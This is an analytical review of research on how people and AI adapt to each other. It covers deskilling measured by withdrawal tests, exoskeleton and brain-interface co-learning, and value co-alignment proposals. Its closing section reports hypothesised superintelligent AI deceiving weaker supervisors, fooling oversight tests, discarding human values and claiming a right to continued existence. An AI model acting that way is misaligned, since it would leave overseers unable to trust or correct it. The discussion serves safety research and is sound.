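People who oversee an AI can catch its mistakes only if they know the work well enough to recognize them. Researchers can check whether they still do with a withdrawal test. They let some people use AI for a while, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with that of people who never had it.

Suppose a clinic hires trainees who judge 60 of 100 skin lesions correctly. For a year, half of them work with an AI program and half without it. The trainees using the program get 90 right, but it could score about that much alone, so their score doesn't show what they have learned. The clinic then switches the program off for a day. The trainees who never had it now get 75 right. If the others get 80, they have learned more with the program than they would have through ordinary practice. If they get 62, the program has mostly done the work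 for them, and their own judgment has barely improved.

Without the comparison group, the clinic would see a rise from 60 to 62 and might conclude that the program did no harm. The clinic also needs to know where people started. A trainee who goes from 60 to 62 has learned little, while an experienced doctor who goes from 85 to 62 has lost skill.

Performance with an AI can even be a misleading guide to performance without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with a game in which players try to hold as many discs as possible. The better people did with an AI's help, the worse they tended to do without it (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 people). Without the AI, they had no reliable advantage over people who had never had it, but they rated their own unaided play as more successful.

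### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports withdrawal tests on American adults recruited online. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, some as simple as 5/6 − 1/3. About half of them had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so people could get it by typing "answer?". After 12 problems the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

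The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading comprehension questions. The table shows what people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
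| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People who are bad at fractions could solve three with the AI but not without it, so the researchers kept 185 of the 191 people with AI and only 120 of the 163 without. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short pretest before anyone had AI, and the gap in accuracy shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been due to chance.

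Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation, separate from ability. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. This may be right, but the people without AI had just practiced on 11 or 12 similar problems, which gave them less reason to skip the next one.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. In the second experiment, the 61% of people with the assistant who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who reported not using it at all solved 89%. They were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with, even though the groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, so the differences may not come entirely from how people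 used the assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same weakness. People who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, against 3.86 for people who had not asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 software developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone was told to complete two tasks as fast as possible, within 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

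Developers who had the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical developer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors themselves.

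They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had AI by how they used it.

| What the developer did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
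| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI, so these ways of using AI preserved learning but did not clearly add to it. The groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so people who ask for explanations may be people who learn more anyway. But the first and fourth rows differ only in whether people went back to understand the code, and those who did took about four and a half minutes longer.

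### Students with chatbots and tutors

A designer can also decide how the AI helps instead of leaving it to the user. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4 in Turkish high school mathematics classes: a plain chatbot and a tutor that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Access to AI raised pupils' scores during practice. On the exam, which they took without AI, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 0.19 standard deviations lower than pupils who had never had AI. A drop of that size would move an average pupil in a group of 100 from the middle to about 42nd from the bottom. Pupils who had used the tutor scored 0.01 standard deviations lower, which is practically no difference. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports these figures, which cover 839 pupils. The tutor avoided the harm,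 but as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, that does not mean pupils learned more than they would have without it.

Other trials have found that people who used AI later do better without it than people who didn't. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference could be due to chance, and they wrote somewhat better essays unaided. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the immediate gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

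About 9% of the AI users had the chatbot do the work for them, which Contractor and Reyes call automation. These students handed in better essays on the first day but had lost that advantage a week later. "Augmentation" users, who worked with the AI and mostly asked it to explain things, kept a lead on the tests. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. But many trials in this field test specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to ordinary chatbots.

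The largest randomized trial, Li, Bray and colleagues' *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), points the same way. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including coaches that asked questions and simulated clients to interview, and most made students attempt a problem before seeing an answer. Classes were randomly assigned to use the tools immediately or a term later. The tools raised exam scores, mostly from supervised exams on paper, by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The trial was too small to show which tools worked. Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the trial compares the instructors' tools with whatever students would otherwise have done.

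*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI tutors and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. People can also learn from a machine that isn't helping them at the time, as expert players of the board game Go have done by studying how AI programs play.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students with ChatGPT scored 89% on a programming task, against 69% for students without it, but remembered less of the material. They scored 41% against 53% on a quiz right afterwards, and 39% against 52% two days later. Because the gap barely changed, the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster.

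Part of the disagreement may come from what students do with the time that AI saves. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups worked for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading. Pupils doing homework can stop earlier. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on homework fell by 30%. Their scores on monthly exams without AI fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% on the high school entrance exam and by 24% on the college entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

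This is the most worrying result in the literature, but it does not come from a randomized trial. The Decoder reports that pupils discovered AI on their own at different times and that the researchers relied on pupils' own reports of their use. The method compares changes over time in pupils who had started using AI with changes in those who had not. If pupils turned to AI because they were already losing interest in school, a decline that would have happened anyway would look like an effect of AI.

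### The fall in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Hospitals judge these doctors by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%).

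The Polish study was a before-and-after comparison with no group of doctors who never had AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, doing nearly twice as many examinations as before. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women. The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the examination in more than a third of cases. The two centers with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if luck had raised their earlier rates.

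Two other numbers in the same data fit a change in patients at least as well as a loss of skill. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still below their earlier rate without it. They also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062). Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced would hardly change over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But the doctors' experience also makes it surprising that three months of part-time AI use could wear away decades of practice. The doctors may have kept the skill but stopped looking as hard because they were used to waiting for the software to mark something.

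*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to that reading. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7% of examinations before, 31.5% with the software and 30.0% afterward. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, but had no significant gain after it was removed, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade after doctors stop using AI.

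The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either, and trainees normally improve with experience, which could hide a loss of skill. Its estimate for experienced doctors is also too imprecise to rule out a modest decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better on their own, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

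### Minutes, months and years

Most of the experiments that removed AI gave people less than an hour with it and tested them straight afterwards.

| Study | Time with AI | When people worked unaided | Compared with no AI, or with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 10 to 15 minutes | Immediately | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately | Worse |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | One session | Immediately and two days later | Worse both times |
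| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately and a week later | Better, but less so after a week |
| Li and colleagues | A full term | Course exams | Better |
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months, on some days | Other days in the same months | Worse |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 69 to 312 examinations each | The following months | No clear change |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Part of a 30-month period | Monthly and entrance exams | Worse |

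A test given right after training can rank training methods wrongly. *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026) describes an experiment without AI in which people learned to give chest compressions. Learners who had full guidance throughout did better right after training than those whose guidance gradually faded, but much worse thirty days later. People tested five minutes after losing access to an AI may also do badly because they are annoyed or still expect help, which would look like a lost skill.

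Longer experience with other technology suggests that people do eventually lose skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No trial of AI has followed working adults for nearly that long.

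### From lost skill to lost agency

Even if AI erodes skills, people may not lose control over their lives. Sailors used to find their position from the sun and stars. Most now use GPS and could not do it the old way, but few people would say GPS has disempowered them. They still choose where to go, and they can get there more safely and in worse weather. By this argument, a bad result on a withdrawal test shows that people depend on AI as they depend on roads and electricity.

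van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, apply similar reasoning to medicine. They call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who practices spotting growths less can pay more attention to inspecting the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth, much as people adapted to calculators and autopilot.

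People need some skills to judge the tool itself. A sailor can check GPS against the coastline, the depth of the water or a second receiver, none of which requires astronomy. But a doctor who wants to know whether her program has missed a cancer has to read the photograph, which is the skill the program has replaced. A developer who has to find the error in code that an AI wrote has the same problem. A doctor who can no longer recognize a wrong answer can still refuse to sign a report, but she has no good reason to refuse one report and sign another. She is also less able to tell whether the vendor's threshold for a biopsy matches her own view of whether a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy is worse, so she loses some of her say over the aims.

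van de Sande and colleagues accept part of this. They think reallocation becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the automation is missing or misleading, and they want doctors to practice regularly with the AI off. Autopilot, one of their reassuring examples, is less reassuring on this point. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, research on pilots shows that automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to notice what is happening, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

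Defenders of the GPS argument can answer that not everyone has to be able to check the AI's work. Most drivers cannot find a fault in their brakes and rely on mechanics who can. A clinic could keep a few doctors in practice, or have a second AI check the first. This would protect patients, and how many people keep the skill would matter more than whether any one doctor does. But the other doctors would be signing off on the basis of someone else's judgment, and a second AI only helps if someone can tell which one is right when the two disagree.

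A person can also lose agency while keeping all their skills, for example when a chatbot gives them a false picture of their own situation. Researchers call this situational disempowerment, and a withdrawal test would not detect it.

There is little direct evidence so far that using AI weakens people's ability to check it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews several studies, including the fractions, developer, Turkish and Polish ones, and notes that none can replace a delayed test of whether people can still verify what an AI produces. Shen and Tamkin's questions about errors come closest, but the developers answered them minutes after finishing the tasks.

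## Robots, exoskeletons and brain implants that learn with their users

In most of the experiments on chatbots and diagnostic programs, people adapted to an AI that stayed the same. Mutual adaptation requires the AI to change too. Robots, exoskeletons and brain implants are good for studying this because researchers can record changes in both the person's gait or brain signals and the machine's settings.

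### Robots that co-exist with people

In *Humans Co-exist, So Must Embodied Artificial Agents*, Kuehn, La Delfa and colleagues (2025), roboticists at the KTH technical university in Stockholm, call today's robots "stagnant" and "generic" and think people are left to adapt to them. Engineers train a robot on huge collections of data before it enters a home or workshop, and its abilities then stay fixed. The data cover many kitchens but not the one the robot will work in. Since the robot cannot adapt, the people there rearrange their habits around it.

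If such robots became common, habits everywhere might converge on whatever suits the robots, an effect Kuehn and colleagues call "steamrolling". Their evidence comes mainly from language models, including an estimate that 35% of computer science abstracts now have a language model's style. It is a guess that robots would standardize kitchens in the same way.

They want robots that "co-exist" with people instead, and they define the word formally. An interaction is reciprocal if the next state of each side depends on the present state of the other. Suppose a robot always puts the pans in the cupboard by the door, and its owner learns to look there. So far, only the robot has influenced the owner. The interaction becomes reciprocal if the owner keeps moving the pans next to the stove and the robot starts putting them there.

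A robot that learned how to manipulate its owner would also be reciprocal, so the definition adds a condition about benefit. Kuehn and colleagues assume that each party can rate how well the whole arrangement is going. If Q is that rating, the robot co-exists with its owner if there is some moment T after which, at every time t and for both raters,

Q(t, with the robot) ≥ Q(t, without the robot)

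The definition requires that, after a settling-in period, the owner and the robot both always judge the household to be doing at least as well as it would without the robot. A bad first month doesn't disqualify the robot, because trying new behavior can make things worse before it improves them. A robot that makes no difference to the ratings also passes, so the definition covers commensalism as well as mutualism.

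Kuehn and colleagues do not specify Q in their formula, because they think it depends on the setting and changes over time. In practice, the manufacturer would probably decide what it means for a robot to rate a household. They don't specify T either, so a seller could answer any complaint by saying that the settling-in period isn't over. The formula covers only one person in a closed system. Kuehn and colleagues think it extends easily to more people, but a robot that suits one resident may get in another's way.

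"Without the robot" could also mean two things. Suppose a robot has cooked for ten years and its owner can no longer cook. The robot looks indispensable compared with switching it off today, but it may look much less good compared with ten years in which the owner had kept cooking. Kuehn and colleagues explain their formula as comparing the robot with its removal, which favors a robot that has made its owner dependent. A withdrawal test would reveal that dependence.

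The definition does not mention agency. An owner who had stopped deciding anything could still give the household top marks.

### Who learned?

Researchers have studied mutual learning for more than twenty years, mostly on a small scale. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) reviewed 82 papers and classified 69 of them (84%) as two-way, meaning that person and machine adapt to each other. Of the rest, five described one-way adaptation, four described both styles, and four did not specify. The 84% does not show how common two-way adaptation is in robotics generally, because two-way learning was a condition for including a paper. The review also left out studies of motor adaptation, which are among the most relevant here.

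The 77 papers the review describes in detail mostly examine how well the team performs, how people make decisions, whether they trust the machine and how they think it works. Ten collected their data through interviews, video and similar methods. More than half of the studies for which the review gives a number of participants had fewer than 20.

A rising team score doesn't show whether the person, the machine or both learned. Researchers can find out by stopping one or both from learning and comparing the results. The table gives an invented example in which people use a robot arm to move blocks. It shows how many blocks they move in an hour after a month.

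| | The machine stops learning | The machine keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| The person stops learning | 40 | 50 |
| The person keeps learning | 55 | 75 |

Learning by the machine alone adds 10 blocks, and learning by the person alone adds 15. If these gains just added together, the pair would move 65 blocks when both learn. It moves 75, so the extra 10 come from the two learning together. If it had moved only 60, the two kinds of learning would have interfered with each other, for instance because the machine kept changing just as the person had got used to it.

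Engineers can stop a machine from learning by no longer updating its settings, but nobody can stop a person from learning, so researchers have to approximate a person who doesn't learn. They can bring in a new person for every session while the machine keeps what it has learned, but then the machine learns about people in general instead of one person. They can also record someone's signals on the first day and train the machine on the recording, but the recorded signals don't change in response to what the machine does.

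At the end of the study, the researchers could also give each person a machine that had learned with somebody else. If people did as well with it as with their own, the machine would have learned the task rather than its user.

### Robots in rescue teams

None of the robot-team experiments comes close to the full design. In *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021), 24 people each worked with a virtual robot to free a simulated earthquake victim. The robot could lift or break large rocks, while the person could lift only small ones but understood which rocks would fall. Each person played an easier level five times and a harder one three times. The robot learned from a score based on how long each stage took and how much harm the victim suffered.

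People rated how smoothly the teamwork went. The ratings started high, fell in the second and third runs, recovered in the fourth and fifth, fell again when the harder level began and then partly recovered. Much of this pattern comes from the design, because the robot tried its three ready-made ways of working one after another in the first three runs, whatever the person did. It began choosing by results only in the fourth run, so ratings could have recovered because people had learned to work with the robot, because the robot had dropped its worse methods, or both. A comparison group with a robot that did not learn would have helped to separate these explanations.

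The robot tracked only how many rocks remained and which method had scored best at that stage, so it learned nothing directly about its partner. Van Zoelen and colleagues were mainly interested in what people and robots do while adapting, and they identified 23 recurring patterns. Five were stable arrangements, such as taking turns to work and wait, and 18 were sudden changes, often after one partner surprised the other.

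They use "co-adaptation" for changes within seconds to hours, "co-learning" for changes that develop over hours to weeks and last beyond the session, and "co-evolution" for changes over weeks to years. By these definitions, their own experiment studied only co-adaptation. In a simulated search and rescue with 35 people, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) later tested ways of designing tasks to encourage co-learning. Kumar and colleagues list no measure of team performance for that study.

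*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* studied people connected to a robot by a leash. Kumar and colleagues' review lists 18 participants. One recurring pattern was that people responded quickly when leadership passed between them and the robot, because the leash always connected them. The review counts the study as two-way adaptation but lists the robot as remotely controlled, so its human operator probably did the adapting on the robot's side.

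### Learning to walk with an exoskeleton

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears to assist their movements. Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, come closest to separating the person's learning from the machine's. Fifteen young, healthy people who had never worn an exoskeleton walked on a treadmill with motorized frames on both ankles, for nearly ten hours over six days. The researchers measured how much energy they burned, compared with wearing the same frames with the assistance off. (The saving compared with ordinary shoes would be smaller, because the frames add weight to the legs.)

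On the first day, a standard pattern of assistance reduced people's energy use by 10% on average. The researchers then randomly divided people into three groups. For one group, the exoskeleton's assistance never changed. For another, software tried a series of patterns for two minutes each, estimated how much energy people used with each one and moved toward the best, continuing each day from where it had stopped. For the third group, the software did the same but started afresh every day.

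| What the exoskeleton did in training | Energy saved with the standard pattern afterwards | Energy saved with the person's own pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 28% | Not tested |
| Kept adapting from day to day | 31% | 39% |
| Started adapting afresh each day | 18% | 12% |

In the group with continuous adaptation, the energy saving from the standard pattern rose from about 10% to 31%. The pattern had not changed, so the extra 21 points came from changes in the users. Switching to the customized pattern added about 9 more. Poggensee and Collins conclude that training produced about half of the 39% saving and customization about a quarter. As people learned, they saved more energy while drawing less mechanical power from the exoskeleton. This contradicts a common theory among designers that a machine has to supply more power to save more energy.

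Participants kept learning throughout the experiment, so it doesn't show how much a customized pattern would have helped a beginner. Some of the 9 points may come from assistance that would suit any experienced user, not from customization. The software settled on a stronger push than the standard pattern gave, and the standard pattern came from a two-day pilot with people who were not yet fully trained. The groups were also small, and several people in the group with the fixed pattern did very well on the first day, so that group's improvement could be chance.

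These results weaken the claim that fixed machines work poorly with their users. People who trained with the unchanging exoskeleton eventually saved about as much energy with the standard pattern as those who trained with the adapting one, although they took longer to reach that point (an estimated 218 minutes against 131). The exoskeleton that started afresh each day gave the worst results of the three. A pianist can master a piano partly because the keys stay where they are, and a machine that keeps changing may be harder to master. The adaptation that worked best varied a lot at first and then settled.

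People can also keep such a skill. *Metabolic cost adaptations during training with a soft exosuit* reports that the energy people saved with a suit assisting the hips rose from 6.2% to 10.3% over five sessions and was still 10.1% five months later. This is skill in using the machine, though, and Poggensee and Collins did not measure how their participants walked afterwards without assistance. Their later study, *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users* (2024), found that strong ankle assistance made muscles around other joints work harder, and it recommends watching for overuse injuries.

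### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface turns brain signals into commands for a device. Some use implants, and others use a cap that picks up electrical signals through the scalp. In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) describe how they trained two men with paralyzed arms and legs to use such a cap in a competition for disabled users of assistive technology. Each man controlled a runner in a video game, mainly by imagining moving his hands or feet. Correct commands sped the runner up and wrong ones slowed it down. The runner would finish the race in 54 seconds with perfect control, 162 seconds with no commands, and 240 seconds with only wrong commands.

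Between their first four and last four racing sessions, one man's average time fell from 139 to 117 seconds and the other's from 146 to 118. The share of correct commands rose from 54% to 94% for the first man and from 82% to 97% for the second.

The researchers recalibrated the decoder, the software that interprets the signals, only twice for each man. They trained new decoders on fresh data after every session but discarded most of them because they performed no better in simulation. The men kept learning, and their signals for imagined hand and foot movements grew steadily easier to tell apart, even after the last recalibration.

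The game also changed when the first man suggested triggering the third command differently, by imagining one movement and then quickly the other. His average time fell from 130 seconds in the last ten races with the old method to 112 in the first ten with the new one. He alternated between the methods during that period, so practice is an unlikely explanation. Here the user adapted the machine by talking to its engineers. Researchers can easily overlook this if they look only for software that updates itself.

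The second man won the gold medal. The first set the competition record, 90 seconds, in the qualifying round, but took 190 seconds in the final a few hours later. His usual signal for imagined hand movements had disappeared, and he finished later than he would have if he had sent no commands.

A study of two men with no control group can't show that mutual learning works better than other methods. Perdikis and colleagues use the rival teams as a comparison, because the six that answered a questionnaire had focused on improving their software. But the teams also had different pilots, and the questionnaire doesn't show how well any of them would have done with the other kind of training.

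In more recent systems, the software adapts to the user's brain. UCSF's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface* describes AI that accounts for changes in brain signals as a person learns. According to UC Davis, the system works week after week without recalibration. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, who used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He could speak through it at 56 words a minute, and he kept a full-time job.

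Testing what he can do without the implant is the wrong test, because the disease had taken his speech before he received it. His case is the best one for treating a machine as part of the person, as in the example of Otto's notebook.

### Copilots

An AI can also complete a movement that the user has only begun. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a cap whose software infers what the wearer is trying to do and helps finish it. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) explains how this works with a robotic arm. A camera finds four blocks and four crosses on a table, and the user steers the robotic arm by attempting to move their own legs or arms. When the robotic arm comes within 2.54 centimeters of an available block, it picks the block up by itself, and it sets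 the block down when it comes equally close to a cross.

Three healthy people and one paralyzed person moved single blocks with and without this help.

| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyzed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

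In a longer task with four blocks, in which users could correct mistakes, the paralyzed participant succeeded 93% of the time with the copilot and could not complete the task without it, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review. With a similar copilot for moving a cursor, this participant hit targets 3.9 times as fast as without it, and the healthy participants 2.1 times as fast. Very few people have tried the system, though. The researchers tested two other paralyzed people for a day but did not continue, because these participants' brain signals changed too little when they tried to move their legs.

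The comparison switches the copilot on and off without holding the user's or the system's learning fixed, so it shows how much the copilot contributes but not whether either of them learned.

### Whose movement is it?

Software controls the arm's last few centimeters of movement, so one can ask whether the user moved the block. The sense of agency, the feeling of causing what one does, is an unreliable guide. According to the theory that Mitelut and colleagues draw on, a user who expects the arm to take the left-hand block and sees it do so should feel that they took it, however much the software helped. If the software makes a wrong correction, the movement should feel like someone else's act. The feeling would therefore depend mostly on whether the software guessed right.

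A better test is to give the user a different goal and see whether the result changes. The copilot detects the blocks and crosses but has no information about which ones the user wants. If the task specifies one block and one cross, software choosing both at random would succeed once in 16 attempts, or about twice in 32. The paralyzed participant succeeded 10 times, so the participant's own signals probably determined most of the choices, which makes the copilot a form of augmentation.

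The more the software fills in, the less the result depends on the user. The arm grips any available block that it comes close enough to, including one that the user only wanted to pass over. In one trial under an earlier version of the rule, the arm failed to take the right block and took a wrong one. In *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface*, Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024) leave much more to the software. The user supplies only a general intention, and a pre-trained AI settles the details. The researchers hope this will help people with cognitive impairments, who often cannot use ordinary brain interfaces.

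In a conversation, the details presumably include the wording. Being able to take part is a large gain for someone who otherwise could not. But people often care about their words as much as their general point, and a user who can't easily reply may find it hard to object to a sentence that is nearly right. The man with the speech implant was better protected because the device decoded the words he was attempting to say, and he marked 92% of the sentences as at least mostly correct.

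If the brain's responses to errors prove to be reliable signals, a machine could use them to detect that it has misread its user without waiting for a complaint. In a study listed by Kumar and colleagues, Dimova-Edeleva and colleagues (2022) investigated whether people's brains respond differently to their own errors and to those of a machine partner. Ehrlich and Cheng (2018) explored using such error signals to correct a robot. The two studies had 11 and 18 participants.

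Onlookers have trouble telling whether a person or an AI is controlling a robot. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026), 50 people watched eight short clips of a humanoid robot talking and gesturing. In some clips a person controlled its voice, face and movements remotely, and in others an AI did, using the same cloned voice and face. Viewers rated each clip from −10 (certainly AI) to 10 (certainly human). The average ratings for the two kinds of clip differed by 0.34 points, and the researchers' test ruled out a difference larger than 2.

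The clips lasted between 5 and 40 seconds, and viewers might do better if they had a long conversation themselves. The operators were also not asked what they felt. But the study's design suggests that in practice the AI in such robots may take over whenever the operator is busy. A customer could then blame the operator for a remark the AI made up, and because the voice and face would not help to settle the matter, only a record of who was in control at that moment could do so.

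## Proposals that people and AI should shape each other's values

Some researchers expect AI to change what people want and care about. They propose a co-adaptation of values, in which people and AI change each other's values as they interact. An exoskeleton, by contrast, adapts to how its wearer walks but doesn't influence where the wearer wants to go.

### Super co-alignment

The most ambitious proposal comes from Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*. They start from the problem of controlling an AI much more intelligent than its overseers, who could not reliably judge its work. Some researchers have therefore tried using a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one. In one experiment, GPT-4 showed much of its full ability when supervised by a far less capable model at the level of GPT-2. Zeng and colleagues object that a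 stronger model could deceive its supervisor, and that a superintelligence might have no reason to keep learning from a weaker one.

They also doubt that a superintelligence would keep the values people gave it. They expect it to be able and willing to revise human values, and to ask for rights of its own, such as privacy, dignity and continued existence. They therefore conclude that imposing present human values on it would not be enough, and that people and AI would have to work out shared values together, with people changing too. But if a superintelligence is likely to discard human values, that could also be a reason not to build one.

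The plan combines outside oversight with an inner concern for people. Automated oversight systems would test the AI in many situations, trace any departure from human values to its cause inside the model, and correct it. People would make the final decisions. This requires tools that can read a model's values from its internal workings, and tests that a cleverer system can't fool. The safeguards must also change as human morality changes, and Zeng and colleagues suggest algorithms that learn from past moral progress. They describe what these tools should do but do not build them.

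The inner concern would lead the AI to avoid harm because it cares about others, even where no rule applies. Zeng and colleagues take their model from mammals, whose care for their young gradually extended to mates, relatives and groups. They would first give the AI a sense of self, including a record of its experiences and an understanding of how its actions affect others. They would then add theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and finally empathy. They cite early experiments in which software agents that imagined themselves in another's position gave up some of their advantage to help. They want developers to start while people can still control AI, much as parents teach a young child.

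An agent that helps others in a simple experiment may have learned only that helping scores well. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that theory of mind would make an AI better at deceiving people. They rely on oversight to catch an AI that lacks concern for people, and on the AI's concern for people when oversight is weak. Neither would work against a superintelligence that did not care about people and could fool its overseers.

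Zeng and colleagues have drafted principles that ask people to respect the privacy of AI, AI to be altruistic and accept constraints, and both to respect each other's autonomy. They admit that none of this guarantees harmony.

### Bidirectional alignment and governed mutualism

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers, most of them published between 2019 and January 2024, and criticizes the common view of alignment as a one-way process with a fixed goal. It adds a process called "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people to understand AI, criticize it, work with it and adapt to it. For example, a patient who learns when a medical chatbot tends to be wrong has aligned herself with AI in this sense, without changing any of her values.

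Shen and colleagues expect people's values to change as they use AI, and they want developers to keep up with those changes. But their standard is still what people ought to do, as individuals or societies define it. Zeng and colleagues would let the AI help define the standard.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, takes the idea of mutualism from ecology. His "conditional mutualism under governance" is a relation in which both sides gain, provided that institutions keep it reversible and open to challenge. He gives it a mathematical form. People and AI systems each have a level of viability, trust and social legitimacy, and AI systems also have a level of development. The state of society gets a score:

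J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

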